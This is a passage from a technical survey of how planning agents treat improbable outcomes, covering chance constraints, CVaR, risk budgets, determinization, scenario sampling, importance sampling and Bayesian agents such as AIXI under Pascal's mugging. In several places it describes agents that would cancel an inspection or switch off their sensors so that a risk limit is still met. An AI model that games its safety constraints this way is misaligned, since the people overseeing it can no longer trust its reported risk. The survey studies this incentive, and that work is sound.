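Unlike a cutoff, a chance constraint applies to a failure that the designer has specified in advance, and the planner counts the total probability of that failure, however unlikely each way it could happen. This avoids the partition problem. Boris and Doris, the two commanders with identical missiles, each have a 0.4% chance of hitting an occupied building. A limit of 0.3% on hitting any such building stops both, no matter how many versions of the accident Doris distinguishes. A joint limit also accounts for small risks that add up within a plan.

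Under both rules, severity stops mattering once the probability is low enough. If the limit on collisions is one in a million, a plan with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of a collision that destroys a city is as acceptable as one with the same chance of a collision that dents a fender. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, treat every failure as the end of the mission, which makes sense for an unmanned submarine that either survives or doesn't. For other systems, the designer can define several types of failure and limit the probability of each separately. The flight to Bedford has a 1% limit on missing one of the passenger's goals and the much stricter limit on entering the storm. The planner still ignores differences in damage within each type.

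The planner also gains nothing by reducing a risk that is already within the limit, and it will take all the risk the limit allows if that saves time. A designer could instead penalize the planner heavily for each failure. Ono and colleagues object that a penalty can't guarantee any particular bound on the probability of failure. That is true of a penalty chosen in advance, but the two approaches are closely related, because many planners enforce the limit by searching for a penalty that produces the permitted failure rate. The penalty then depends on how hard the limit is to meet, not on how bad the failure would be.

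Operations researchers raised a similar complaint decades ago. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) called chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". It compared them with stochastic programming with recourse, in which a plan's cost includes the cost of correcting problems afterward.

A chance constraint also doesn't protect an agent from a Pascal's mugger who promises a vast reward. The constraint limits only the probability of a named failure, such as a collision. Handing over a wallet isn't such a failure, so the agent still minimizes an expected cost that a large enough promise can dominate. If the mugger instead threatens to cause the failure, only the probability that he will do so counts toward the limit, however much damage he describes.

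Ayton and Williams think a fixed limit on the risk of failure is too crude, because mission designers will accept more danger for a greater reward. They let the limit rise with the plan's expected reward. This suits their submarine, which should approach a rock for a valuable sample but not for a slightly better one. In an agent with unbounded rewards, a variable limit would make matters worse, because a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of an enormous reward raises the expected reward and therefore the permitted risk of failure. The designer would have to cap the limit.

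### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst cases. The designer chooses a share β, such as the worst 5%, and calculates

CVaR = (1/β) × (sum of probability × loss over the worst share β)

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes, each with a 1% chance of an accident. On the first it might knock over a shelf, and on the second it might rupture a chemical tank.

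| Route | Chance of accident | Damage | Average loss | Average over worst 5% | Average over worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the shelf | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Past the tank | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $2 million | $10 million |

A limit of 1% on the chance of an accident allows both routes, so the robot goes past the tank if that saves a few seconds. If the designer instead requires the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes to stay below $50,000, only the route past the shelf is allowed.

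CVaR is almost the reverse of tail discounting. CVaR at 1% averages only the worst 1% of outcomes, which tail discounting with a 1% cutoff ignores, including both accidents. This makes CVaR more sensitive than expected value to remote disasters, because any loss with a probability p below β adds p × loss / β to the average. If an agent assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to a threat of losing 10¹⁸ utils, the expected loss is 100 utils, but the threat adds 10,000 to the average over the worst 1%. CVaR is therefore safe to use when there is a known ceiling on the damage, as there is for a delivery robot, but it would make an agent with unbounded losses easier to threaten than maximizing expected value would.

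*Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion* (2025) tested how much the choice of β matters, using a simulated surface vessel that switches its sensors on and off to save energy. The vessel broke its risk limit 1.61% of the time when the controller averaged the worst 10% of cases, 0.57% with the worst 5%, and 0.43% with the worst 1%. All three settings met the target of less than 2%, and moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% reduced violations only slightly. From the first setting to the last, sensor energy rose from 41% to 48% of what the vessel would use with every sensor always on.

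Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, usually relies on a weaker constraint. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the standard formulation limits the expected total cost of a run, which doesn't guarantee that any particular run stays within the limit. An expected cost of 1 could mean a cost of 1 in every run, or a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000. *SteinGate* (2026) replaces the expected cost with a function the designer can shape, for instance to make the penalty grow steeply as a run's total cost gets high.

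An expected-cost limit can also enforce a chance constraint if the designer sets the costs correctly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, limits to δ the chance of entering any unsafe state during steps 0 to T. Each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), and each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), so the total cost is the number of unsafe states minus δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe states at or below δ, and the chance of entering at least one can't be higher than that expected number. The guarantee is exact only if the system weights all steps equally. Learning systems often weight later steps slightly less, so the true risk can exceed δ by a small amount.

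### What happens to the budget when the agent replans

Most robots plan a short way ahead, take one step, observe the result and plan again. If every new plan is allowed the full probability of failure again, the total risk can be much higher than the designer intended.

An agent that resets its risk limit whenever it replans can exceed the limit set for the whole task. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang et al., 2021) illustrates this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves and a 10% limit on the chance of crashing over the whole track. A car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first curve at 100 mph or the second at 90, and no chance of crashing on either at 70. It plans to take the first at 100 and the second at 70, which uses the entire 10%. If it survives the first curve and then replans with a new 10% limit, it takes the second at 90. Its overall chance of crashing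 is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

The excess grows with more steps. Suppose the designer wants at most a 1% risk over 100 steps, and the planner looks 10 steps ahead, so each plan is allowed a tenth of that risk, 0.1%. The planner carries out only the first step of each plan, so it may put the whole 0.1% on that step. After 100 steps the allotted risk adds up to 10%. In general, the allotted risk can exceed the limit by a factor equal to the number of steps in each plan.

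Huang and colleagues' remedy is to carry the budget forward. For each action, the planner subtracts from the budget the chance that the action leads directly to a collision, plus an upper bound on the chance of a collision during an emergency stop immediately after. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle stops. The designer can also let the budget grow by a fixed amount per step, which suits a vehicle that runs indefinitely. On the racetrack, the car has used up its budget after the first curve and takes the second at 70. An identical car that started at the second curve could take it at 90. Keeping the total risk at 10% therefore makes two cars facing the same danger behave differently, because of a risk that one of them has already survived.

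In 1,000 simulated runs at a T-junction with a limit of 1%, the planner that carried its budget forward collided 1.0% of the time. A planner that reset its budget collided only 0.1% of the time, because it planned as if it would receive no new observations and the junction held only one risky event. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the danger illustrated by the racetrack example. Huang and colleagues also ran a harder scenario with a realistic limit of one in a million and saw no collisions in 1,000 runs. That is too few runs to test the limit, since the result is compatible with a collision rate of about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the limit.

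Wang and Gros's controller tracks the probability of finishing the mission safely, rather than the risk already taken. At each step, it calculates this probability for the old plan from the system's current state, and a new plan must be at least nearly as safe. The old plan always passes this test, so the controller always has an option. After a run of bad luck, the probability may be well below the original target, but the average over many missions stays on target. In a test that required 88.63% of missions to succeed, 99.88% of 100,000 simulated missions did, because Wang and Gros enforced the limit with a very cautious sampling method.

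Other controllers avoid a reset in different ways:

- *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) calculates every probability from the system's initial state instead of its latest measured one.
- *PRO-SPECT* (2026) plans for teams of drones and ground vehicles. When it replans some of a drone's tours, it sets their budget according to the chances of success on the remaining tours, so that the limit for the mission still holds.
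- Fleming and Cannon, in *Time-Average Constraints in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, have the controller remember actual violations and limit their average over a period. This makes sense for a room that is sometimes too warm, but not for a crash.

None of this removes the conflict between planning before and after new information. In the chemical plant example, an inspection has a 50% chance of finding a worn valve. Suppose the agent must also keep the risk of an explosion within one in a million. Running the plant whatever the inspection finds carries a risk of 0.95 in a million, so that plan is allowed. If the inspection finds wear, the risk rises to 1.9 in a million. Wang and Gros's rule requires a new plan to be only about as safe as the old one, so the agent may keep running the plant. If the limit instead applies afresh after the inspection, the agent has to stop the plant.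 Knowing that, it would rather cancel the inspection, because running without one is within the limit and produces a full day's output instead of half a day's on average. An agent with a cutoff cancelled the inspection for much the same reason.

### Measured failure rates

Recent experiments show planners staying within their limits on average, at limits far looser than those for aircraft.

*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to inspect another one without entering a keep-out zone around it. With a 2% limit on how often it could enter the zone, the spacecraft did so 0.47% of the time and covered 98.7% of what it had to inspect. With a fixed safety margin, the conventional approach, it entered the zone 1.14% of the time and covered slightly less. A planner with perfect knowledge of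 the spacecraft's position entered 0.38% of the time, so the learned policy had little room to improve.

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) tested a robot that could go through a busy picking zone or around it. Without a limit on the probability of contact, the robot made contact 30.7% of the time. Tightening the limit from 30% to 2% raised the average trip cost from 22.41 to 33.99.

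| System | Limit | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft inspection | 20% | 13.3% |
| Spacecraft inspection | 2% | 0.47% |
| Spacecraft inspection | 1% | 0.5% |
| Robot near a picking zone | 30% | 26.8% |
| Robot near a picking zone | 2% | 1.1% |

The robot's rates are averages over time, and individual runs at the middle settings could exceed the limit, partly because the best way to meet such a limit may be to alternate between routes. If one route has a 30% chance of contact and the other 1%, using each half the time meets a limit of 15.5%, but anyone near the robot when it takes the riskier route faces a 30% chance.

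A planner can also misestimate the risk. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) compared planners that check the risk limit only at discrete time steps with planners that check it continuously. In the most cramped environment, none of the plans from the discrete-time planners stayed within the limit between steps.

Planners often overestimate the chance of a collision. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which robots collided much less often than their planners predicted. Such overestimates make robots overcautious and can leave them frozen in place. The opposite error, probability dilution, is more dangerous. Suppose a one-meter obstacle is somewhere on a line that a robot must cross. If the obstacle's position is known to within a 5-meter stretch, the estimated chance of hitting it is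 20%, and a 1% limit forbids the crossing. If its position is known only to within a 200-meter stretch, the estimate falls to 0.5%, and the crossing is allowed. A planner that controls its own sensors could therefore meet the limit by switching them off.

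## Planners that prune or never sample unlikely branches

Many planners ignore improbable events to save time. If each action can turn out in ten ways, a plan of ten actions can unfold in ten billion ways, too many for a robot to examine before it has to move. Some planners treat every action as having a fixed result, and others examine a few hundred randomly chosen futures. These shortcuts leave out unlikely outcomes even if the designers never chose a probability cutoff.

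### Planning on the most likely outcome

Determinization turns a planning problem that involves chance into one that doesn't. The best-known example is FF-Replan, which won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it works:

1. Keep the most likely outcome of each action and delete the others.
2. Find a plan with an ordinary planner, which assumes that actions have fixed results.
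3. Carry out the plan until something unexpected happens.
4. Plan again from the new situation.

This rule can discard outcomes that are far from negligible. If an action has two possible outcomes, FF-Replan ignores the less likely one whether its chance is 49% or one in a million. The rule also has the partition problem. Suppose an action succeeds 40% of the time. If the designer lists failure as a single outcome, the planner treats the action as certain to fail, but if the designer lists three kinds of failure with a 20% chance each, the planner treats it as certain to succeed.

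Replanning makes up for these errors when the agent can recover from an unexpected outcome. Two of the competition's problems involved driving with a risk of a flat tire. In one, the driver could call for a spare at a price, and FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials. In the other, a flat tire with no spare ended the trial, and FF-Replan reached the goal in only 7 of 30 trials, while another planner succeeded in all 30.

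Pruning can also remove an outcome needed to reach the goal. In one travel problem, the last step of each trip rarely worked, so the traveler had to keep repeating it. The planner FF-Replan removed the successful outcome because it was unlikely, found no plan, and failed all 30 trials.

Yoon and his coauthors also tested a version that treats every possible outcome as a separate action. It solved the travel problem every time and succeeded in 71% of trials on the 2006 competition's driving problems, where the original version always failed. But it plans as if it could choose the outcome, so it treats even the least likely success as certain. *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) reports that this version took more than twice as many moves as necessary to get a simulated racing car to the finish. It could plan never to accelerate and rely on rare control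 errors to move the car in the right direction.

### Irreversible mistakes

Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux worked out when determinization loses crucial information. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their conditions. There must be more than one route to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which route it takes, and the agent must be able to make a dead end less likely without giving up on the goal.

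Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof who can either call for help, which is certain to come, or climb down, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The most likely result of climbing is a safe descent, so FF-Replan climbs, even though replanning can't help after a fatal fall. The version that can choose any outcome also climbs if it looks for the shortest plan. It calls for help only if the designer assigns higher costs to less likely outcomes, for instance a cost of −log p to an outcome with probability p.

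A designer could instead have the planner assume the worst. Pineda and Zilberstein tried this on ten maps where only some places had spare tires. Planning as if every move caused a flat tire succeeded in all 50 trials on each of nine maps, and in 28 on the tenth, where the planner ran out of time. Planning as if tires never went flat succeeded in 30, 10 and 4 trials on the first three maps and in none on the other seven. But they note that assuming the worst would work poorly for the racing car, and they found no simple rule for choosing which outcomes to keep.

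Recent work still finds these weaknesses. *From CAD to POMDP* (2025) compared a deterministic and a probabilistic planner for robots that take apart worn-out products, where a screw may have rusted in place. With no uncertainty, the deterministic planner was optimal. As uncertainty grew, the probabilistic planner became faster, provided there was another way to take the product apart. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on a kitchen table along the way. FF-Replan generally goes straight to the desk and has to come back if the cup isn't there.

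Replanning more often helps with some failures. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026), checking the situation after every action and replanning raised a robot's success rate by 9 percentage points on two-action tasks and 12 on five-action tasks. Replanning was unlikely to help when the robot's learned model lacked an action that the task required. A robot can also replan too often, because the vision-language models that interpret its camera images may change their answers drastically from one image to the next. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), the robot therefore replans only if its plan has become improbable, an action is unsafe, or the plan has run out.

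Determinization is less risky when it only guides a search. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses it to find landmarks, which are conditions that any successful plan must meet at some point. These landmarks then guide a planner that works by random simulation.

### Allowing a few exceptions

Pineda and Zilberstein's own planner ignores fewer surprises. The designer divides each action's outcomes into primary ones, which the planner always considers, and exceptions, which it considers at most k times in any course of events. After k exceptions, the planner assumes there will be no more and scales up the probabilities of the primary outcomes so that they total one. If k exceptions occur while the agent is carrying out a plan, it makes a new plan that allows k more. FF-Replan is the special case with one primary outcome per action and k = 0.

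Here are the results for the racing car on one course, with one primary outcome per action:

| Exceptions allowed | Expected number of moves | Planning time, compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.16 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 16.42 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 16.19 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 16.10 | 48% |
| No limit | 16.03 | 100% |

Allowing one exception removed most of the loss and added very little planning time. On another course, though, allowing three exceptions made planning slower than with the full model.

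Counting exceptions is a crude way to decide what to ignore, because a one-in-a-billion outcome counts as much toward the limit as one with a 10% chance. A long plan can also be almost certain to exceed the limit. If each of 1,000 actions has a 1% chance of an exception, the chance of more than one is about 99.95%. The planner RFF, which Pineda and Zilberstein also describe, instead extends its plan until the total chance of reaching any situation the plan doesn't cover is below a chosen threshold.

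### Searching over sampled scenarios

DESPOT, a planner for agents with incomplete information about their situation, leaves the probabilities unchanged but considers only a sample of possible futures. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, define a scenario as a starting situation plus a list of random numbers that determine the outcome of every later chance event. The planner draws K scenarios and looks for the policy with the best average result across them. It considers every action but only the observations that occur in the sample.

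Sampling makes the search tree much smaller. With three actions, ten possible observations and a plan ten steps long, a full tree has about 590 trillion branches at its last level. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT's tree has at most about 30 million. Ye and colleagues found that 500 scenarios can be enough even for some very large problems. DESPOT penalizes complicated policies to avoid fitting its policy too closely to the sample. If the agent observes something that wasn't in the sample, it follows a simple default policy until it plans again.

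Sampling also creates a cutoff that nobody announced. If an event has probability p, the chance that K independent scenarios all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴷ

| Probability of the event | Chance that 500 scenarios all miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 99.95% |

When the planner doesn't sample an event, it treats the event's probability as zero. When it samples the event once in 500 draws, it treats the probability as 1 in 500, which is 2,000 times too high for a one-in-a-million event. These errors average out over many sets of samples, but the agent has to act on one set at a time. A car that draws new scenarios at every step might brake for a danger at one moment and ignore it the next.

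Sampling avoids the partition problem. With 500 scenarios, the missile commanders Boris and Doris would each have a 13% chance of missing their 0.4% risk of an accident, however many versions of the accident Doris distinguishes. Sampling also happens to protect an agent from Pascal's mugger, since a sample of 500 has only a 5 in 100 trillion chance of including a future in which he keeps his promise.

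Estimating a rare event's probability accurately takes far more samples than observing the event. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the typical relative error of an estimate from m samples as about 1/√(mp), where p is the event's probability. To estimate a probability of 0.001 with a relative error of 10%, a planner needs about 100,000 samples.

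Making a planner more cautious doesn't add the scenarios missing from its sample. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts several sampling planners to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and in its experiments they had fewer very bad results. Pariente (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, gets similar caution by changing only how an existing planner calculates costs. But a planner that averages the worst 1% of 500 equally weighted scenarios is averaging five of them, and an accident that isn't in the sample can't be among those five.

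### How much pruning can cost

Suppose a planner drops some of an action's outcomes, with a total probability of ε. Let A be the average value of the outcomes it keeps and B the average value of those it drops. The action's true expected value is

(1 − ε) × A + ε × B

After dropping the second group, the planner scales up the remaining probabilities to total one, so it calculates a value of A. Its error is

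A − [(1 − ε) × A + ε × B] = ε × (A − B)

A and B both lie between the lowest and highest possible values, so the error can't be larger than ε × R, where R is the highest possible value minus the lowest.

Suppose the planner drops outcomes with a total probability of one in a million. If values range over 100 points, the error is at most 0.0001, which will rarely matter. If they range over a billion points, the error can be as large as 1,000, so the planner might not give up one point to prevent an expected loss of 1,000.

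The error can also build up. If R is the range of possible values for the whole plan and the planner drops probability ε at each of n steps, its estimate of the plan's value can be off by up to n × ε × R. Over 1,000 steps, that is 0.1 points for the smaller range and a million points for the larger. The planner may overrate one plan and underrate another, so the plan it picks can be worse than the best one by up to twice this error.

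Pruning can cause an arbitrarily large error if utility is unbounded. Ignoring the mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ happy days changes the expected value by 100 utils, and he can make that change as large as he likes by promising more. Pruning therefore approximates expected utility when utility is bounded, but can be a different decision rule when it is unbounded. Ye and colleagues' guarantee for DESPOT also assumes a maximum reward, and the possible error grows in proportion to that maximum.

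Sampling also leaves ε, the probability of the outcomes the planner misses, unknown. If none of 500 sampled scenarios includes an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the accident's probability is still about 0.6%. At that probability, ignoring the accident could put the planner's value estimate off by 0.6 points if outcome values span 100 points, or by six million if they span a billion.

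One solution is to prune only when pruning can't change the decision. *Simplified POMDP Planning with an Alternative Observation Space and Formal Performance Guarantees* (2024) bounds how far an action's value in a simplified model can be from its value in the original. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses such bounds to decide when a simplified model is good enough. If one action is worth between 40 and 45 and another between 30 and 38, the planner can choose the first. If the second could be worth as much as 42, the planner has to restore some of the detail it left out. A planner could use the same method to decide when to bring back unlikely outcomes, so that a disaster would count whenever it was bad enough to affect the choice. This works only if the planner knows how bad the omitted outcomes could be.

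### Drawing rare events on purpose

A planner can also use importance sampling, the method Wu and Hilton used to estimate the chance of rare outputs, to draw harmful events more often than they would occur. If an event has true probability p and the planner draws it with probability q, the planner weights each draw by p/q.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) added importance sampling to the DESPOT planner in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*. In one test, a tiger is behind one of two doors, with only a 1% probability of being behind the right-hand one. Opening the right-hand door loses the agent 10,000 points if the tiger is there and earns 10 if it is not. The agent can also listen, which loses it one point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

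Opening the right door immediately has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1 points. If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, the chance that it is on the right falls to about 0.18%. Opening the right door still loses about 8 points on average, but there is now a 41% chance that none of 500 ordinary scenarios has the tiger on the right. With importance sampling, the planner put the tiger behind the right door in 60% of its initial draws instead of 1%, and gave each of those draws a weight of 1/60. It performed almost optimally with 32 scenarios, while ordinary DESPOT did not get as close with 500.

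The average scores on all five simulated tasks were as follows, where higher is better:

| Task | Ordinary DESPOT | With importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Two doors | −2.20 | 3.75 |
| Avoiding an aircraft collision | −1.05 | −0.44 |
| Finding landmines | −11.09 | −3.69 |
| Collecting rock samples | 18.37 | 18.68 |
| Pac-Man with hidden ghosts | 317.90 | 326.92 |

The rock task contains no rare disasters, and the small difference there is within the margin of error.

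Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. In a staged scene, a pedestrian walked toward one building and suddenly turned toward another. Ordinary DESPOT had hardly sampled that possibility, so the vehicle sped up and then had to make an emergency stop. With importance sampling, the vehicle held its speed, then slowed down in time. In 15,000 simulated drives with each planner, importance sampling cut the collision rate to about a quarter of ordinary DESPOT's, with similar travel times.

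Raising the penalty for a collision did not reduce the collision rate much. This makes sense if the planner often fails to sample collisions, since the penalty affects its choice only when a collision is in the sample. A designer whose agent takes reckless risks may therefore need to change which futures it samples, as well as the size of the penalty.

A planner that draws some events more often still needs a way to choose them. For the vehicle, Luo and colleagues studied near-collisions and identified three causes, including pedestrians who change direction and brakes that fail several times in a row. For the simulated tasks, the planner learned which events to emphasize from 50,000 practice runs, and *LEADER* (2022) similarly learns which driving situations deserve more attention. Neither approach can emphasize a danger that is missing from the simulator.

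Importance sampling also removes the accidental protection against Pascal's mugger. To get the most accurate estimate, a planner should sample each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its value. This product is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 for the mugger's promise and about 1 for the nearly certain loss of a wallet worth one util. A planner that followed this formula would spend about 99% of its samples on futures in which the mugger keeps his word.

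### Unlikely words in language models

Language models also discard small probabilities when generating text, but these are usually the probabilities of actions rather than consequences. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and many systems remove the unlikely tokens before choosing one. For example, a system may keep the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, then rescale those probabilities to total 100%. Suppose an assistant has a 0.01% chance of starting to type a command that deletes a user's files. If the system removes the token that begins the command, the assistant won't type it. By contrast, an assistant that has already settled on a command and ignores a 0.01% chance that it will delete the files runs the command anyway. If an agent uses a language model to predict the results of its actions, however, removing unlikely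 tokens can also remove unlikely consequences from the prediction.

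## Bayesian agents that drop improbable hypotheses

A planner that prunes or samples is given a model of the world. Theorists also study an agent that starts without one. It considers every world a computer program could simulate and learns from experience which one it is in. Nobody can build this agent, but proofs about it show how a probability cutoff affects an agent that has to learn everything.

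### An agent that considers every program

The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. A hypothesis is a program that gives the probabilities of the next percept from everything that has happened so far. Before the agent has seen anything, each hypothesis has a weight of

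w = 2⁻ᴷ

where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million and a 40-bit one at about one in a trillion. The agent updates these weights by Bayes' rule and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI's rewards have a maximum, and later rewards count for less, so their total is bounded. Problems arise when a designer replaces reward with an unbounded quantity, such as Pascal's count of happy days.

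### Why simplicity does not tame vast payoffs

As Yudkowsky noted, simplicity weights depend on the length of a program, not on how long it runs or how much memory it uses. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program of at most n bits can print before it stops. B eventually outgrows every function f that a computer can calculate. A program that prints f(n) + 1 needs a fixed number of bits for f, plus a few more to write n (1,000 takes only ten). For large n, this program is shorter than n bits, so B(n) is at least f(n) + 1.

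Now take a world in which the agent will enjoy B(n) happy days. Its program is only some fixed number of bits, c, longer than n, so it adds at least

2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ × B(n)

to the agent's expected utility. B outgrows 2²ⁿ, so these contributions get larger and larger as n increases, and the sum has no finite value.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general version for a single choice. If a computer can calculate the utility function, expected utility converges exactly when that function is bounded. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that keeps acting and learning, under four main assumptions:

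- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero.
- A program can calculate a positive lower limit on that probability from the environment's description.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find finite beginnings of histories that guarantee as much of it as one likes.

The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same sense, expected utility is always undefined. Experience does not fix this, because however much the agent has seen, some environments reproduce all of it exactly and then deliver an enormous payoff whatever the agent does. These environments fit the evidence perfectly, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probability.

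A divergent sum is a worse problem than Pascal's mugging. A commenter in the forum thread *tactics against antipascal mugging* remarks that paying the mugger is at least an answer, whereas a divergent sum gives none.

De Blanc lists four possible ways to avoid this problem. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, though a similar theorem might still apply. Its utility function could be uncomputable. It could consider fewer hypotheses. Or its utility function could be bounded, which may be the simplest solution.

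A designer could shrink the set of hypotheses by penalizing programs that need a lot of time or memory. Yudkowsky considered this and called it a hack, because it would also favor the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

### Wider classes of utility function

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. Their agent can have any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they share a long enough beginning. They prove that this agent always has an optimal policy, but without continuity it may have none. For example, if first pressing a button at step t gives utility 1 − 1/t, the agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step always gives more utility.

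This does not get around de Blanc's theorem, because a continuous utility function must be bounded when the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts. If utility were unbounded, it would remain unbounded after at least one possible first step, then after at least one second step following it, and so on. These steps form a history whose every beginning leaves utility unbounded, which continuity rules out. Pascal's count of happy days is not continuous, since the final total remains open after any beginning, however long.

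### Hanson's penalty

Robin Hanson's penalty changes the agent's beliefs instead, by giving it a chance of only about 1/N of controlling the fate of N people. If the mugger's story takes n bits to describe, it adds about

2⁻ⁿ × (1/N) × N = 2⁻ⁿ

to the expected number of lives saved. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger N, and the sum converges because the simplicity weights add up to at most one. Hanson's penalty breaks de Blanc's second assumption. A program that calculated lower limits on these probabilities would also give upper limits on the payoffs, and B grows too fast for any program to do that.

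The drawback is that some claims become impossible to believe. Suppose N is a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Random noise would produce any particular stream of k bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so k bits of evidence can't favor the mugger's story over noise by a factor of more than 2ᵏ. Receiving a million bits a second for a century allows a factor with about 10¹⁵ digits, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁰⁰ needed. The agent would have to disbelieve even a well-tested physical theory that implied people alive today will determine whether a googolplex of descendants exist.

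The agent's choices can still respond to evidence. If the mugger does something that is a billion times more likely if his story is true than if it is false, the expected number of lives saved by paying him rises about a billionfold. The agent may then pay him while remaining almost certain that he is lying.

As Kosonen objected, the penalty has less force when the vast stakes concern only one person. It does not help the agent in de Blanc's theorem, because that agent's utility depends only on its own percepts.

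### Adding a cutoff

Suppose instead that the agent ignores every hypothesis with a weight below t. As with the outcomes of a game, at most 1/t hypotheses can have a weight of t or more, so expected utility is finite if each of them gives a finite value. But some may not give a finite value. The rules of the St Petersburg game are short, so a hypothesis in which the agent is offered a game with unlimited prizes could easily have a weight of at least t.

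Even a finite answer depends heavily on the cutoff t. A cutoff of one in a trillion keeps hypotheses of up to 39 bits. Each extra bit can admit a payoff that outweighs all the earlier ones, so the agent's estimates don't converge as the cutoff is lowered. In an ordinary planner, by contrast, sampling more scenarios makes the estimates more accurate.

The choice of programming language also affects which hypotheses survive. If the mugger's story takes 35 bits in one language and 45 in another, its weight is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ in the first and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the second. An agent with a cutoff of 10⁻¹² would keep the story only in the first language. De Blanc's theorem, by contrast, holds for any programming language.

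The partition problem returns here because many programs can describe the same world. In de Blanc's example of a suitable prior, the agent adds up the weights of equivalent programs. A hundred equivalent 45-bit programs have a combined weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is above the cutoff, although each alone is below it. No general procedure can determine whether two programs are equivalent, so a designer can't solve this by telling the agent to merge them all.

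### Deleting a hypothesis or setting it aside

An agent can delete an improbable hypothesis for good, or leave it out of the current decision but keep updating its weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a weight that is ever zero stays at zero, as Cohen and Hutter (2020) note in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

Suppose an agent running a chemical plant ignores hypotheses with a probability below 10⁻¹², and it assigns a probability of 10⁻¹³ to the hypothesis that a new type of valve sticks in cold weather. Each cold day, it gets a reading that is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the agent leaves the hypothesis out of its decisions but keeps updating its probability, it will start taking the hypothesis into account after two such days and be about 99% sure of it after fifteen.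 But if it deletes the hypothesis, it will never come to believe it, no matter how many valves stick.

Deleting hypotheses is especially dangerous before the agent has learned much, because the true hypothesis usually starts with a tiny weight. One that takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so any ordinary cutoff would delete it before the first observation.

Setting hypotheses aside avoids this but saves no memory, because the agent must still store every hypothesis it ignores. The agent may also foresee that new evidence will raise the probability of a danger above the cutoff. This gives it a reason to avoid the evidence, as the agent that cancelled the valve inspection did.

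Rescaling the remaining weights can also make an agent ignore the risk of death. Some programs stop producing percepts partway through, which many theorists interpret as the agent's death. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of death each time. The first step's reward counts half, the next a quarter, and so on. Always acting safely is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. A common adjustment ignores programs that have stopped making predictions and scales up the rest. Here it would raise the value of always taking the risk to 2, because the agent would no longer count the chance of dying.

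### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that sets hypotheses aside and is cautious about the ones it keeps. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the models of the world by their current weight.
2. Keep models from the top of the list until their total weight exceeds a share β.
3. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
4. Follow the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

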